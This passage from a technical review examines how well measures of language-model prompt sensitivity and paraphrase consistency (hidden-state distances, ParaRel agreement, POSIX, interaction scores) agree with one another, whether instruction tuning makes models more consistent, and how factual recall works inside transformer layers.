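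Liu and Chu acknowledge that a straight line may fit such a complex function poorly. The error can be large when the hidden states are far apart, as a model with only two possible answers illustrates. Let the probability of one answer be

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is a score that the model computes from the hidden state. At $z=0$ the probability is 50%, and the slope of $\log p$ is 0.5. If a paraphrase moves $z$ by 10 in either direction, the straight line limits the change in log probability to 5. But when $z$ falls to −10, the log probability actually drops by 9.3. A strict bound would need the steepest gradient anywhere on the line between the two hidden states, and Liu and Chu use only the gradient at the starting point.

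Even a strict bound gives only the largest possible change in the answer, because a distance does not capture the direction of $\Delta h$. In the straight-line approximation, the change is the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient and $\Delta h$. If the two are at right angles, the answer stays the same at any distance. In 3,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, which would reduce the maximum of 1.4 to about 0.03, or a 3% change in probability. Real differences between prompts are not random, so the true change could be much closer to the maximum.

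Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, a measure of how often a model is right under one of two prompts and wrong under the other. Within each model family, models with a larger average bound had higher scores. This is some evidence that the bound is informative, but each family has only two or three models.

Some of the prompt templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last answer option or end by asking for a letter. The most likely next token can reasonably differ between these endings, so part of the measured difference may not be a fault in the model.

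In nine of the 11 models, the template also had more influence than the question on the correct answer's raw score, the number that the model converts into a probability. Similarly, Aissi and colleagues found that hidden states cluster by presentation. But adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a large effect on one raw score might not change the answer.

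### Distance depends on length, cosine does not

Two vectors can move farther apart while pointing in more similar directions, if both become longer. For vectors of equal length $r$ at an angle $\theta$,

$$\text{distance}=r\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}$$

| | Length | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer (made-up values) | 10 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Late layer (made-up values) | 100 | 0.95 | 31.6 |

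Here the distance grows sevenfold even though the cosine similarity rises. So, given the distances that Liu and Chu measured, paraphrases could still have become more alike by the cosine measure that Fierro and colleagues used.

Hidden states become longer with depth, but by very different amounts. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes growth that often reaches several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports smaller increases over the layers it analyses: 4.3 times in GPT-2 small, 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base.

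*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason why the hidden state grows in length across layers. If the vectors that the layers add to it all have length 1 and independent directions, its expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$, so its length grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. Later layers must then add longer vectors to have much effect on the total, which speeds up the growth.

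Vector length also affects the contrast that Liu and Chu draw between language models and other neural networks. They show that ResNet, an image classifier, brings pictures of the same class closer together in its middle stages. They scaled every vector to length 1 for that test, but evidently not for the language models, because two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart and the distances there reach 70. Part of the contrast between clustering in ResNet and moving apart in the language models may therefore come from measuring them differently.

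The length of the final vector has little direct effect on the answer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that a language model normalises its last hidden state before computing the scores for the next token, so doubling that vector doesn't change the scores. If the final vectors of both prompts doubled in length, the distance between them would double and the gradient would halve, so the bound would stay the same. Since Liu and Chu found that the bound rose as well, longer vectors probably do not account for the whole increase.

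### Do the measures agree across models?

Fierro and colleagues report all the measures for the same ten tuned versions of LLaMA, so one can calculate from their published figures whether models that do well on one measure also do well on the others. If the measures agreed perfectly, the correlations below would be 1, or −1 for correlations with spread, because lower spread is better.

| Measures | Correlation across the ten tuned models |
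|---|---|
| ParaRel cosine gap and ParaRel agreement | 0.10 |
| ParaRel cosine gap and MMLU spread | −0.18 |
| ParaRel cosine gap and downstream consistency | 0.35 |
| ParaRel agreement and MMLU spread | −0.64 |
| ParaRel agreement and downstream consistency | −0.16 |
| MMLU spread and downstream consistency | −0.34 |

Downstream consistency here means the average score on paraphrased items.

The first row is the fairest test of whether closer vectors give steadier answers, because both measures use the same dataset. The correlation across ten models is only 0.10, with a 95% interval of about −0.57 to 0.68, so the data do not support a link but do not rule out a moderate one. Adding the base model, LLaMA, raises the correlation to 0.29 because it has both the smallest gap and fairly low agreement.

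With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to differ reliably from zero. Only the correlation between agreement and spread is that large, and it shrinks to −0.19 without Open Assistant 1, which has the lowest agreement and the largest spread.

The vector measure does better in one case. The cosine gap on TaPaCo, a collection of everyday sentences, has a correlation of 0.65 with downstream consistency. The connection may be real, because the downstream tasks also involve judging what ordinary sentences mean. But this is the strongest of several correlations one could calculate, so it may be partly due to chance. The same gap has a correlation of −0.04 with ParaRel agreement.

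How consistent a model appears depends on the measure. Unnatural Instructions has the highest agreement on ParaRel but the second-lowest downstream consistency. Flan V2 has the highest downstream consistency but the third-lowest agreement on ParaRel. Falcon-7B-Instruct does better than its base model on the cosine gap and downstream consistency, but worse on ParaRel agreement.

Fierro and colleagues also compared cosine gaps within each model, at every layer, between ParaRel paraphrases that received the same answer and those that received different answers. If closer vectors led to steadier answers, the first group should have had clearly larger gaps, but the gaps were similar in both groups.

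Elazar and colleagues found similar evidence in older models. They sorted the final-layer vectors of BERT and related models into clusters, which mostly matched the wording of a sentence rather than its subject. A model's consistency had almost no correlation with how well its clusters matched either the wording or the subject, except in one version of BERT. The researchers suggest that distances between vectors mostly reflect features of a sentence that are irrelevant to the answer.

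A model's agreement before fine-tuning is also an uncertain guide to its behaviour afterwards. Elazar and colleagues used extra training to raise BERT-base's agreement on ParaRel from 58.2% to 64.0%. When they fine-tuned that model for SQuAD, a reading test, it did no better on paraphrased questions than a model without the extra training.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer

A hidden state can contain the information needed for a right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. The two larger Qwen2.5 models answered correctly. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and Llama-3.2-1B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 8.

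Venkatesh trained a simple linear model to predict the count from the last token's hidden state, using lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama-3.2-3B, the linear model's predictions explained more than 99% of the variation in the count in the early and middle layers, and 93% at the final layer. In the three models that failed, a component about 85% to 93% of the way through the network committed the model to the wrong answer.

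With five wordings of the same request, Llama-3.2-3B gave these answers:

| Label for the wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 |
| "Tally" | 10 |
| "Simple" | 8 |

Only two of the ten pairs match, so agreement is 20%. Venkatesh also converted the hidden states into number predictions partway through the network. Just before one of the last layers, the prediction was 10 for both the original wording and the "how many" wording, but the final answers were 14 and 10. Judged by those internal predictions, the two wordings would count as consistent.

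The experiment does not prove that the language model had counted the apples. Each extra apple also makes the prompt one token longer, so the linear model may have used the length of the prompt instead of a count. Either way, enough information to give the right answer was present, but the answer did not reflect it.

The difference between two wordings can also emerge late in the network. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) traces a factual question and a paraphrase of it through a model's layers. The later layers shifted towards the correct answer with the original wording, but towards a wrong one with the paraphrase. This is a single example, but it shows why similar vectors in the middle layers do not guarantee the same answer.

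Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look inside a model by comparing how combinations of input words contribute to the output, rather than by comparing whole vectors.

### Which measure suits which use?

The advice of Mizrahi and colleagues to match the summary of accuracy to its purpose applies to measures of consistency too.

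A search system looks for documents whose vectors are close to the vector of the user's query. If two wordings of a query have very different vectors, the user gets different documents, even if the model would have answered both queries identically. The vector measure is therefore the relevant one for search, provided it uses the same layer and kind of vector as the search system.

Someone using a chat model asks a question in one wording and sees one answer. A low spread doesn't help that person if the answer depends on the wording. Agreement between answers measures that dependence directly, but it can be high even when a model is consistently wrong, so all-wordings accuracy is needed to identify such models.

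The developer of a classifier usually fixes the instruction and fine-tunes the model, but the texts to classify still vary in wording. A model that was consistent before fine-tuning may not be consistent afterward, so the developer needs to test the finished classifier, including on texts where a change in wording changes the right label.

Spread alone does not show whether a different prompt would change which model wins a benchmark comparison. If model A scores 70% and 80% under two instructions and model B scores 68% and 77%, their spreads are 10 and 9 points, but A leads both times. For this comparison, the lead under each instruction is more informative than either spread.

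| Use | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search and clustering | Cosine gap on the vectors that the system uses | Results with non-paraphrases that share many words |
| Chat | Agreement between answers to reworded questions | Accuracy, including all-wordings accuracy |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Downstream consistency after the fine-tuning | Accuracy, and results on negated items |
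| Benchmark comparison | Spread, or percentiles of accuracy, across instructions | The difference between models under each instruction |

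## Do other studies find instruction-tuned models more consistent?

The results conflict. Qin and colleagues compared 15 base models with their tuned versions, and in 14 cases the tuned version was less sensitive to the prompt's format. Other researchers found tuned models more sensitive, especially when the wording of an open-ended request changed. The researchers varied different things, asked for different kinds of answers, tested models trained in different ways and measured sensitivity differently.

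### Combinations of words inside the prompt

Qin and colleagues measured how much a change of format alters the effects that words in a question have on the model's output. They call the joint effect of a combination of words an interaction. In their example, "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, though neither suggests one by itself.

To calculate interactions, they replace words with a placeholder token and record a score for the right answer, $v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. The interaction for a set of words $S$ is

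$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible. For two words, this is the score with both visible, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Here are some made-up scores for the answer "beginner":

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 |
| "green" | −3.0 |
| "hand" | −2.5 |
| "green" and "hand" | 1.0 |

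The interaction is 1.0 + 3.0 + 2.5 − 3.0, or 3.5. The word "hand" adds 0.5 by itself and "green" adds nothing. Adding these three effects to −3.0 gives 1.0, the score for the full phrase. The same sum gives the model's score for any number of words. Most effects are negligible, so Qin and colleagues keep only those larger than about a tenth of the largest. Their full method also includes combinations that take effect when any one of the words is visible.

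If an interaction is $a$ under one format and $b$ under another, its contribution to prompt sensitivity is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}$$

The model's score averages this over interactions, questions and pairs of formats. It ranges from 0, if nothing changes, to 2. One question asks which animal does not lay eggs. When the format changed, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, which contributes 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which contributes 2. Any reversal of sign counts as 2, even if the effect ends up barely below zero, so some modest changes count as severe.

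They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five formats that differed in capitalization, colons and option labels. They gave every model the same five formats, which avoids one weakness of the LLaMA comparison by Fierro and colleagues. The table shows the results on ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 | −0.025 |
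| Llama-2-13B | 1.628 | 1.541 | −0.087 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.507 | 1.433 | −0.074 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 | −0.182 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.752 | 1.631 | −0.121 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.695 | 1.631 | −0.064 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1.687 | 1.665 | −0.022 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.578 | 1.368 | −0.210 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.575 | 1.484 | −0.091 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.555 | 1.499 | −0.056 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.555 | 1.425 | −0.130 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.642 | 1.580 | −0.062 |
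| OLMo-7B | 1.699 | 1.587 | −0.112 |
| OLMoE-7B | 1.711 | 1.723 | +0.012 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.728 | 1.650 | −0.078 |

The average falls from 1.65 to 1.56, or about 5%. The tuned model is also less sensitive in 13 of the 15 pairs with a lower cut-off for which interactions to keep (0.05), and in all 15 with a higher one (0.20). The largest change, for Qwen2-7B, is hard to trust because the researchers used a different placeholder token for the base model than for the tuned one. Size can also matter more than tuning, since the untuned Llama-2-70B is less sensitive than the tuned 7B and 13B versions.

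In the researchers' case studies, 60% to 80% of the important interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even though the model gave the same answer under both formats. Across the 50 models, however, models with lower scores tended to give more stable answers, so the measure has some connection to behaviour.

Qin and colleagues also compared each model's final-layer hidden states under different formats. Their cosine similarity was higher in the tuned model for seven pairs and lower for eight. So among the same models, the tuned versions do better on one internal measure, but there is no trend on another.

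They repeated the interaction test on open-ended requests, mainly with Llama-2 models, and then on paraphrased and reordered requests. Tuned models were again less sensitive. The paraphrase result is harder to interpret because the measure compares the effects of the same words under two prompts, and a paraphrase replaces some of those words. The paper doesn't explain how it matches the words in a paraphrase to those in the original.

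### The probability of the whole response

Chatterjee and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2024 with POSIX, an index based on the probability of the model's response. Suppose a prompt has $N$ versions $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and the model responds to them with $y_1,\dots,y_N$. The index measures how much the probability of each response changes when a different version replaces the one that produced it:

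$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

Here $L_j$ is the number of tokens in response $y_j$. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the prompts in a dataset, and a higher value means greater sensitivity. For example, a model might give the single-token answer "Paris" to two wordings, with a probability of 80% under one and 50% under the other. Top-1 agreement would be perfect, but $\psi$ would be $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47.

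They tested base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B on MMLU and on 5,000 open-ended requests from Alpaca. Each prompt had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different formats and 20 paraphrases by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They also trained their own versions of Llama-2 and Mistral only on FLAN, a collection of language-processing tasks with instructions, with no preference training.

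| Test and variation | Llama-2 base | Llama-2 FLAN-only | Llama-2 chat | Mistral base | Mistral FLAN-only | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, format | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| MMLU, paraphrase | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| MMLU, spelling | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Open-ended, format | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
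| Open-ended, paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Open-ended, spelling | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

On MMLU, sensitivity to format fell from 1.12 in the base Llama-2 to 0.81 in the chat version. These values mean that a change of format typically altered the probability of each token by a factor of about 3.1 in the base model and 2.2 in the chat model. Sensitivity also fell in Llama-3 and OLMo, but it rose in Mistral from 1.22 to 1.46.

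Sensitivity to paraphrases on open-ended requests rose in all four families. It rose most in Llama-2, from 0.25 to 0.66, and nearly as much in Llama-2-13B, from 0.23 to 0.59.

Whether instruction-tuned models were more consistent depended on the type of variation. Across the two datasets and four model families, tuned models were less sensitive to format in six of eight comparisons. They were more sensitive to paraphrases and spelling errors in 14 of 16, although some of these differences are tiny.

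The results for format don't carry over to every task, however. Chatterjee and colleagues also varied the format on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Model | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned | BIG-Bench Hard, base | BIG-Bench Hard, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.12 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
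| Mistral-7B | 1.22 | 1.46 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.30 |

The direction reverses in all five pairs. The paper doesn't explain why. The measure and the type of variation can't be the reason, because both stayed the same.

Some of the format sensitivity may have little to do with the answers. On MMLU the models generated five tokens, but an answer needs only a letter, so the index also reflects any text after the letter. One of the 20 formats, as printed, has no place for the question. If the researchers used it in that form, about 10% of the comparisons were between a complete prompt and one missing the question.

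### What one worked example changes

The tests above were zero-shot, which may put base models at a disadvantage because nothing shows them what kind of answer to give. Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with one worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Format, no example | Format, one example | Paraphrase, no example | Paraphrase, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
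| Llama-2 chat | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Mistral base | 1.22 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Instruct | 1.46 | 1.39 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

With one example in the prompt, the base Llama-2 became less sensitive to paraphrases than the chat version, although the chat version was still less sensitive to format. The base Mistral's sensitivity to format fell by more than 80%, while the tuned version's hardly changed. Some of the benefit of tuning in zero-shot tests may therefore come from teaching the model what kind of answer to give, which a base model can also learn from an example.

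### Instruction tuning or later training?

Chatterjee and colleagues treat the chat and Instruct models as products of both instruction tuning and preference training, so comparing them with the base model measures the combined effect. The models trained only on FLAN help separate the two effects. For Llama-2, training on FLAN alone reduced sensitivity to format on MMLU from 1.12 to 0.23, far below the chat model's 0.81. Sensitivity to paraphrases of open-ended prompts barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.27, while the chat model's was 0.66.

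This suggests that instruction tuning itself did not cause most of the chat model's higher sensitivity to paraphrases. But Meta trained the chat model from the base model, not the FLAN-only model, and used different instruction data, so the difference could come from the data rather than from preference training. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the FLAN-only models did well on format because FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions and many prompt templates.

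Instruction tuning can make a model more sensitive even without preference training. On open-ended requests, training Llama-2 on FLAN alone raised its sensitivity to spelling errors from 0.15 to 0.32, compared with 0.25 for the chat model.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, provide a broader test of instruction tuning without preference training. They tuned five base models with one to eight billion parameters on three datasets: LIMA (about 1,000 examples), Alpaca-Cleaned (52,000) and a sample of Tülu-v2 (150,000). Their main question was how much a model should learn from the prompt and how much from the response. They minimised the loss

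$$-\frac{1}{T}\left[\lambda_p\sum_{\text{prompt tokens}}\log P(\text{token})+\lambda_r\sum_{\text{response tokens}}\log P(\text{token})\right]$$

where each probability depends on the preceding tokens and $T$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Standard instruction tuning ignores the prompt tokens, so $\lambda_p$ is 0 and $\lambda_r$ is 1. The researchers tried 35 combinations of weights for each model and dataset, which gave 525 tuned models, and measured POSIX on open-ended Alpaca requests.

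Standard tuning often made models more sensitive than their base versions. This happened to Llama-3-8B with all three datasets. Lower weights on the response tokens consistently gave lower sensitivity.

The paper also emphasises that standard tuning gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all 35 weightings were equally good, each would come first in an average of only 0.4 combinations (15/35).

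The test requests came from the Alpaca collection, as did one of the training datasets, so some models had probably seen them before. A model that has memorised a response to the original wording may assign that response a much lower probability when the wording changes. But memorisation can't explain the result for Llama-3-8B trained on LIMA, because that dataset comes from other sources.

### Questions about values

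In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. They compared five pairs of base and fine-tuned models, including Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with about 70 billion parameters, on questions such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" GPT-4 wrote the questions and about five paraphrases of each. The researchers reviewed the English paraphrases by hand and removed three that changed the meaning.

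Their measure uses a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. This divergence is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. Like POSIX, the measure changes when the probabilities shift, even if the top answer stays the same.

Moore and colleagues found that the base Llama-3-70B was about 60% more consistent than its tuned version across related questions on the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Someone could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other, so this figure does not measure consistency under rewording. However, they also tested paraphrases of a single question, and concluded that base models are more consistent in both cases.

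The tuned models were inconsistent mainly on particular topics. Like the human participants, they varied more on euthanasia than on women's rights, while base models were about equally consistent on every topic. That may mean the base models had steadier views, or that their answers depended less on the question's content.

### Instructions unlike those in training

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) found that tuned models do better with instructions they saw in training than with new ones. They tested only tuned models, so their results don't show whether tuning improves consistency.

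The researchers asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for the tasks in MMLU and part of BIG-bench, and compared these with instructions from the models' own training data. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across instructions in brackets.

| Model | Instructions from training | New instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 (1.7) | 54.2 (5.1) | −3.1 |
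| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 (2.1) | 59.2 (5.2) | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 (2.3) | 49.8 (2.8) | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 (2.3) | 38.5 (4.7) | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 (2.3) | 43.9 (4.9) | −5.2 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. They show a drop of 2.2 points for the largest Flan-T5, but the paper's introduction gives 6.9. For the larger Alpaca model, the paper reports a standard deviation of 14.0 with new instructions, but the figures for the separate task groups average 4.9.

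Accuracy fell for every model and varied more from one new instruction to another, with the standard deviation more than doubling for both Flan-T5 models. The drop was largest when Alpaca sorted texts into several categories, where the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. On MMLU, the drop was less than one point for most models, and T0++ improved slightly. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the new MMLU instructions being similar to those in training. Consistent with this, the models' hidden states for the two sets of instructions were closer together on MMLU than on BIG-bench.

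In another experiment, on seven BIG-bench datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one, though the familiar instruction asked for the same type of output. The model had evidently learned, at least in part, to associate certain phrasings with certain kinds of answer.

The two sets of instructions differ in specificity as well as familiarity. Those from training suited any task of the same type, while the students wrote theirs for specific BIG-bench tasks. Even so, the study shows why the choice of test prompts can affect a comparison with a base model. If the prompts resemble the tuned model's training data, as in the LLaMA comparison, tuning will probably look more beneficial than it would with unfamiliar prompts.

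### Why do the results conflict?

The results differ most clearly between changes of format and changes of wording. Most of Qin and colleagues' evidence in favour of tuning comes from small changes to capital letters, punctuation and labels. POSIX also fell after tuning in most comparisons of this kind, but it usually rose with paraphrases and spelling errors. Tuning may teach a model to ignore layout and follow the request more closely, in which case rewording the request would affect its output more.

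The length of the answer matters too. Llama-2's chat version was slightly less sensitive to paraphrases than the base model on multiple-choice questions, but more than twice as sensitive on open-ended requests. A multiple-choice question allows only a few answers, while a paragraph can give the same advice in many different wordings. POSIX counts those wordings as different responses, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper, so their open-ended results don't show that the advice itself changed.

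This helps explain why Fierro and colleagues found higher top-1 agreement in most of their tuned models. They asked for short factual answers from a fixed list, so different wording could not count as a different answer. Their tuned LLaMA models also had only supervised instruction tuning, which hardly affected sensitivity to paraphrases in the Llama-2 tuned only on FLAN.

Results also vary with the training data and scoring method. Choi found that the effect of fine-tuning for a task depended on the model, the training instruction and whether the model answered by free generation or forced choice.

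These differences still do not explain one conflict. Qin and colleagues and Chatterjee and colleagues both tested Llama-2 on paraphrases of open-ended requests, but Qin and colleagues found the tuned models less sensitive to wording, while Chatterjee and colleagues found the chat models much more sensitive. The two groups used different datasets, and their measures also differ in a way that could produce opposite results.

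### Does POSIX penalise sharper distributions?

A model's output distribution is sharper if it puts more of its probability on its top answer. Suppose two models choose between answers A and B and always prefer the same one, but the second model's log-odds, $\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$, are always four times as large as the first's.

| | First model | Sharper model |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: probability of A under each wording | 88% and 73% | 99.97% and 98.2% |
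| Question 1: $\psi$ | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Question 2: probability of A under each wording | 73% and 27% | 98.2% and 1.8% |
| Question 2: $\psi$ | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Both models keep their answer to question 1 and change their answer to question 2, so their top-1 agreement is the same. But the sharper model has a much lower $\psi$ on question 1 and a much higher $\psi$ on question 2.

Overall, POSIX penalises sharper distributions only when the response changes often. If 2% of a dataset's questions are like question 2 and the rest are like question 1, the first model's POSIX is 0.20 and the sharper model's is 0.10. If 10% are like question 2, the values are 0.27 and 0.42. The two models are equal at about 5%. With 30 tokens of free text, the length Chatterjee and colleagues used for open-ended requests, the exact wording of the response will change often.

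The Llama-2 results fit this pattern. The chat model scored lower than the base model when only the format of an open-ended request changed, and much higher when the wording changed. But we would see the same results if the chat model really did respond more strongly to wording.

The penalty is also partly justified, because a user of the sharper model would see the effect of the wording more clearly. If software draws answers at random according to their probabilities, the first model gives matching answers to the two wordings of question 2 about 39% of the time, and the sharper model only 4% of the time.

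It is unclear whether tuning made these particular models sharper. The 2025 study by Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard instruction tuning hardly changed the average probability of the responses in the Tülu-v2 training data, except in Mistral. But people and other models wrote those responses, and tuning could make a model give much higher probability to its own wording while giving someone else's about the same probability as before. Researchers could test the explanation directly by flattening the tuned model's distribution until it is about as spread out as the base model's, then recalculating POSIX.

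Sharpness could also affect the results for value questions. In the example, the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the two wordings of question 2 is 0.16 for the first model and 0.87 for the sharper one. For question 1, it is 0.03 for the first model and 0.01 for the sharper one. Base models with flatter distributions could therefore look more consistent on controversial topics even if they change their top answer just as often.

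The interaction measure doesn't have this problem when there are two possible answers. Multiplying a model's log-odds by four also multiplies every interaction by four, and the factor cancels when the measure divides the change by the average size. If the Llama-2 chat models are sharper than their base models, this could explain why the chat models scored as more consistent on paraphrased requests under the interaction measure but not under POSIX.

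## How could instruction tuning make a model more consistent?

Fierro and colleagues examined the internals of LLaMA and its ten tuned versions to find out why most of the tuned models had higher agreement on ParaRel. Their explanation builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which divides factual recall into three steps. They concluded that tuning improves the recall of facts about a question's subject, which makes answers more consistent unless tuning also weakens a later step.

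### Three steps in recalling a fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each token separately. Both add a vector to the token's hidden state. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$x_i^{\ell}=x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell}+m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention and $m_i^{\ell}$ from the MLP. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, numbered $j$ here:

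$$a_i^{\ell}=\sum_{j}\sum_{c\le i}A_{ic}^{\ell,j}\,W^{\ell,j}x_c^{\ell-1}$$

The weight $A_{ic}^{\ell,j}$ sets how much head $j$ draws on an earlier token $c$, and the matrix $W^{\ell,j}$ determines what it takes from that token. The MLP then computes

$$m_i^{\ell}=W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}(x_i^{\ell-1}+a_i^{\ell})\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and the two matrices are learned in training.

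Researchers interpret a hidden state $x_i^{\ell}$ from partway through the network by projecting it onto the vocabulary. They multiply it by the model's output matrix $E$, which has one row for each token, so $Ex_i^{\ell}$ gives every token a score. The model normally does this only after the final layer. In GPT-2, the top-scoring tokens for the subject "Iron Man" at layer 40 of 48 include "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

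Geva and colleagues use the sentence "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 correctly continues with "Apple". In their account, this happens as follows:

1. The hidden state at "Music", the last token of the subject, gathers attributes of the company. The MLPs supply most of them. At layer 20, one of the main vectors that the MLP adds there projects to tokens such as "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS".
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token, "by". The word "owned" affects the prediction mainly in the first few layers.
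3. In the upper layers, attention at "by" draws on the hidden state at "Music" and extracts the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

They tested the account by disabling parts of the computation in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, using about 1,200 facts for each. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers for this were earlier. In GPT-2, switching off ten consecutive early MLPs removed about 88% of the attributes from the subject's hidden state, while switching off attention removed less than 30%.

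The third step must select one attribute among many. Before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's hidden state, and the attention update moved it to first place. In GPT-2, this kind of extraction occurred in at least one layer for 68.2% of the facts.

The account does not cover how recall fails, because Geva and colleagues studied only facts that the models answered correctly. Its steps also overlap. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some information about the subject reaches the relation words before the last token uses it. Recall also differs between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared several model families and found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the MLPs do.

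### What changed in the tuned models?

For the first step, Fierro and colleagues projected the hidden state of the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 top-scoring tokens. They then calculated the share of these tokens that appeared in up to 500 Wikipedia snippets that mention the subject, after removing common words and very short tokens. This share, called the attribute rate, was higher in all ten tuned models than in LLaMA.

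For the second step, they first identified the layers that represent the relation. They compared sentence pairs that shared a relation but differed in subject, answer and wording with pairs that had different relations. Cosine similarity fell for both kinds of pair until layer 3. It then stayed roughly level for pairs with the same relation but kept falling until layer 9 for the others, so they took layers 3 to 8 as the relation layers. The cosine gap between the two kinds of pair in those layers was similar for LLaMA and the tuned models, so they found no evidence that tuning improves the representation of the relation.

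In the third step, they counted how often the top token in the attention update at the last position matched the model's final answer. Among the ten tuned models, those that extracted the answer this way more often tended to have higher agreement on ParaRel. The same was true of MLP updates. The table shows the correlations that were significant at the 5% level.

| Layer | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
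| 13 | 0.85 | |
| 14 | 0.75 | |
| 16 | 0.76 | |
| 18 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 19 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 21 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 22 | | 0.74 |
| 27 | | 0.82 |

LLaMA is an exception to this pattern, with one of the highest extraction rates but fairly low agreement. Fierro and colleagues attribute the low agreement to poor recall of attributes. Open Assistant 1 and CoT recalled attributes better than LLaMA but did not have higher agreement, which the researchers attribute to weaker extraction.

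### How could better recall make answers steadier?

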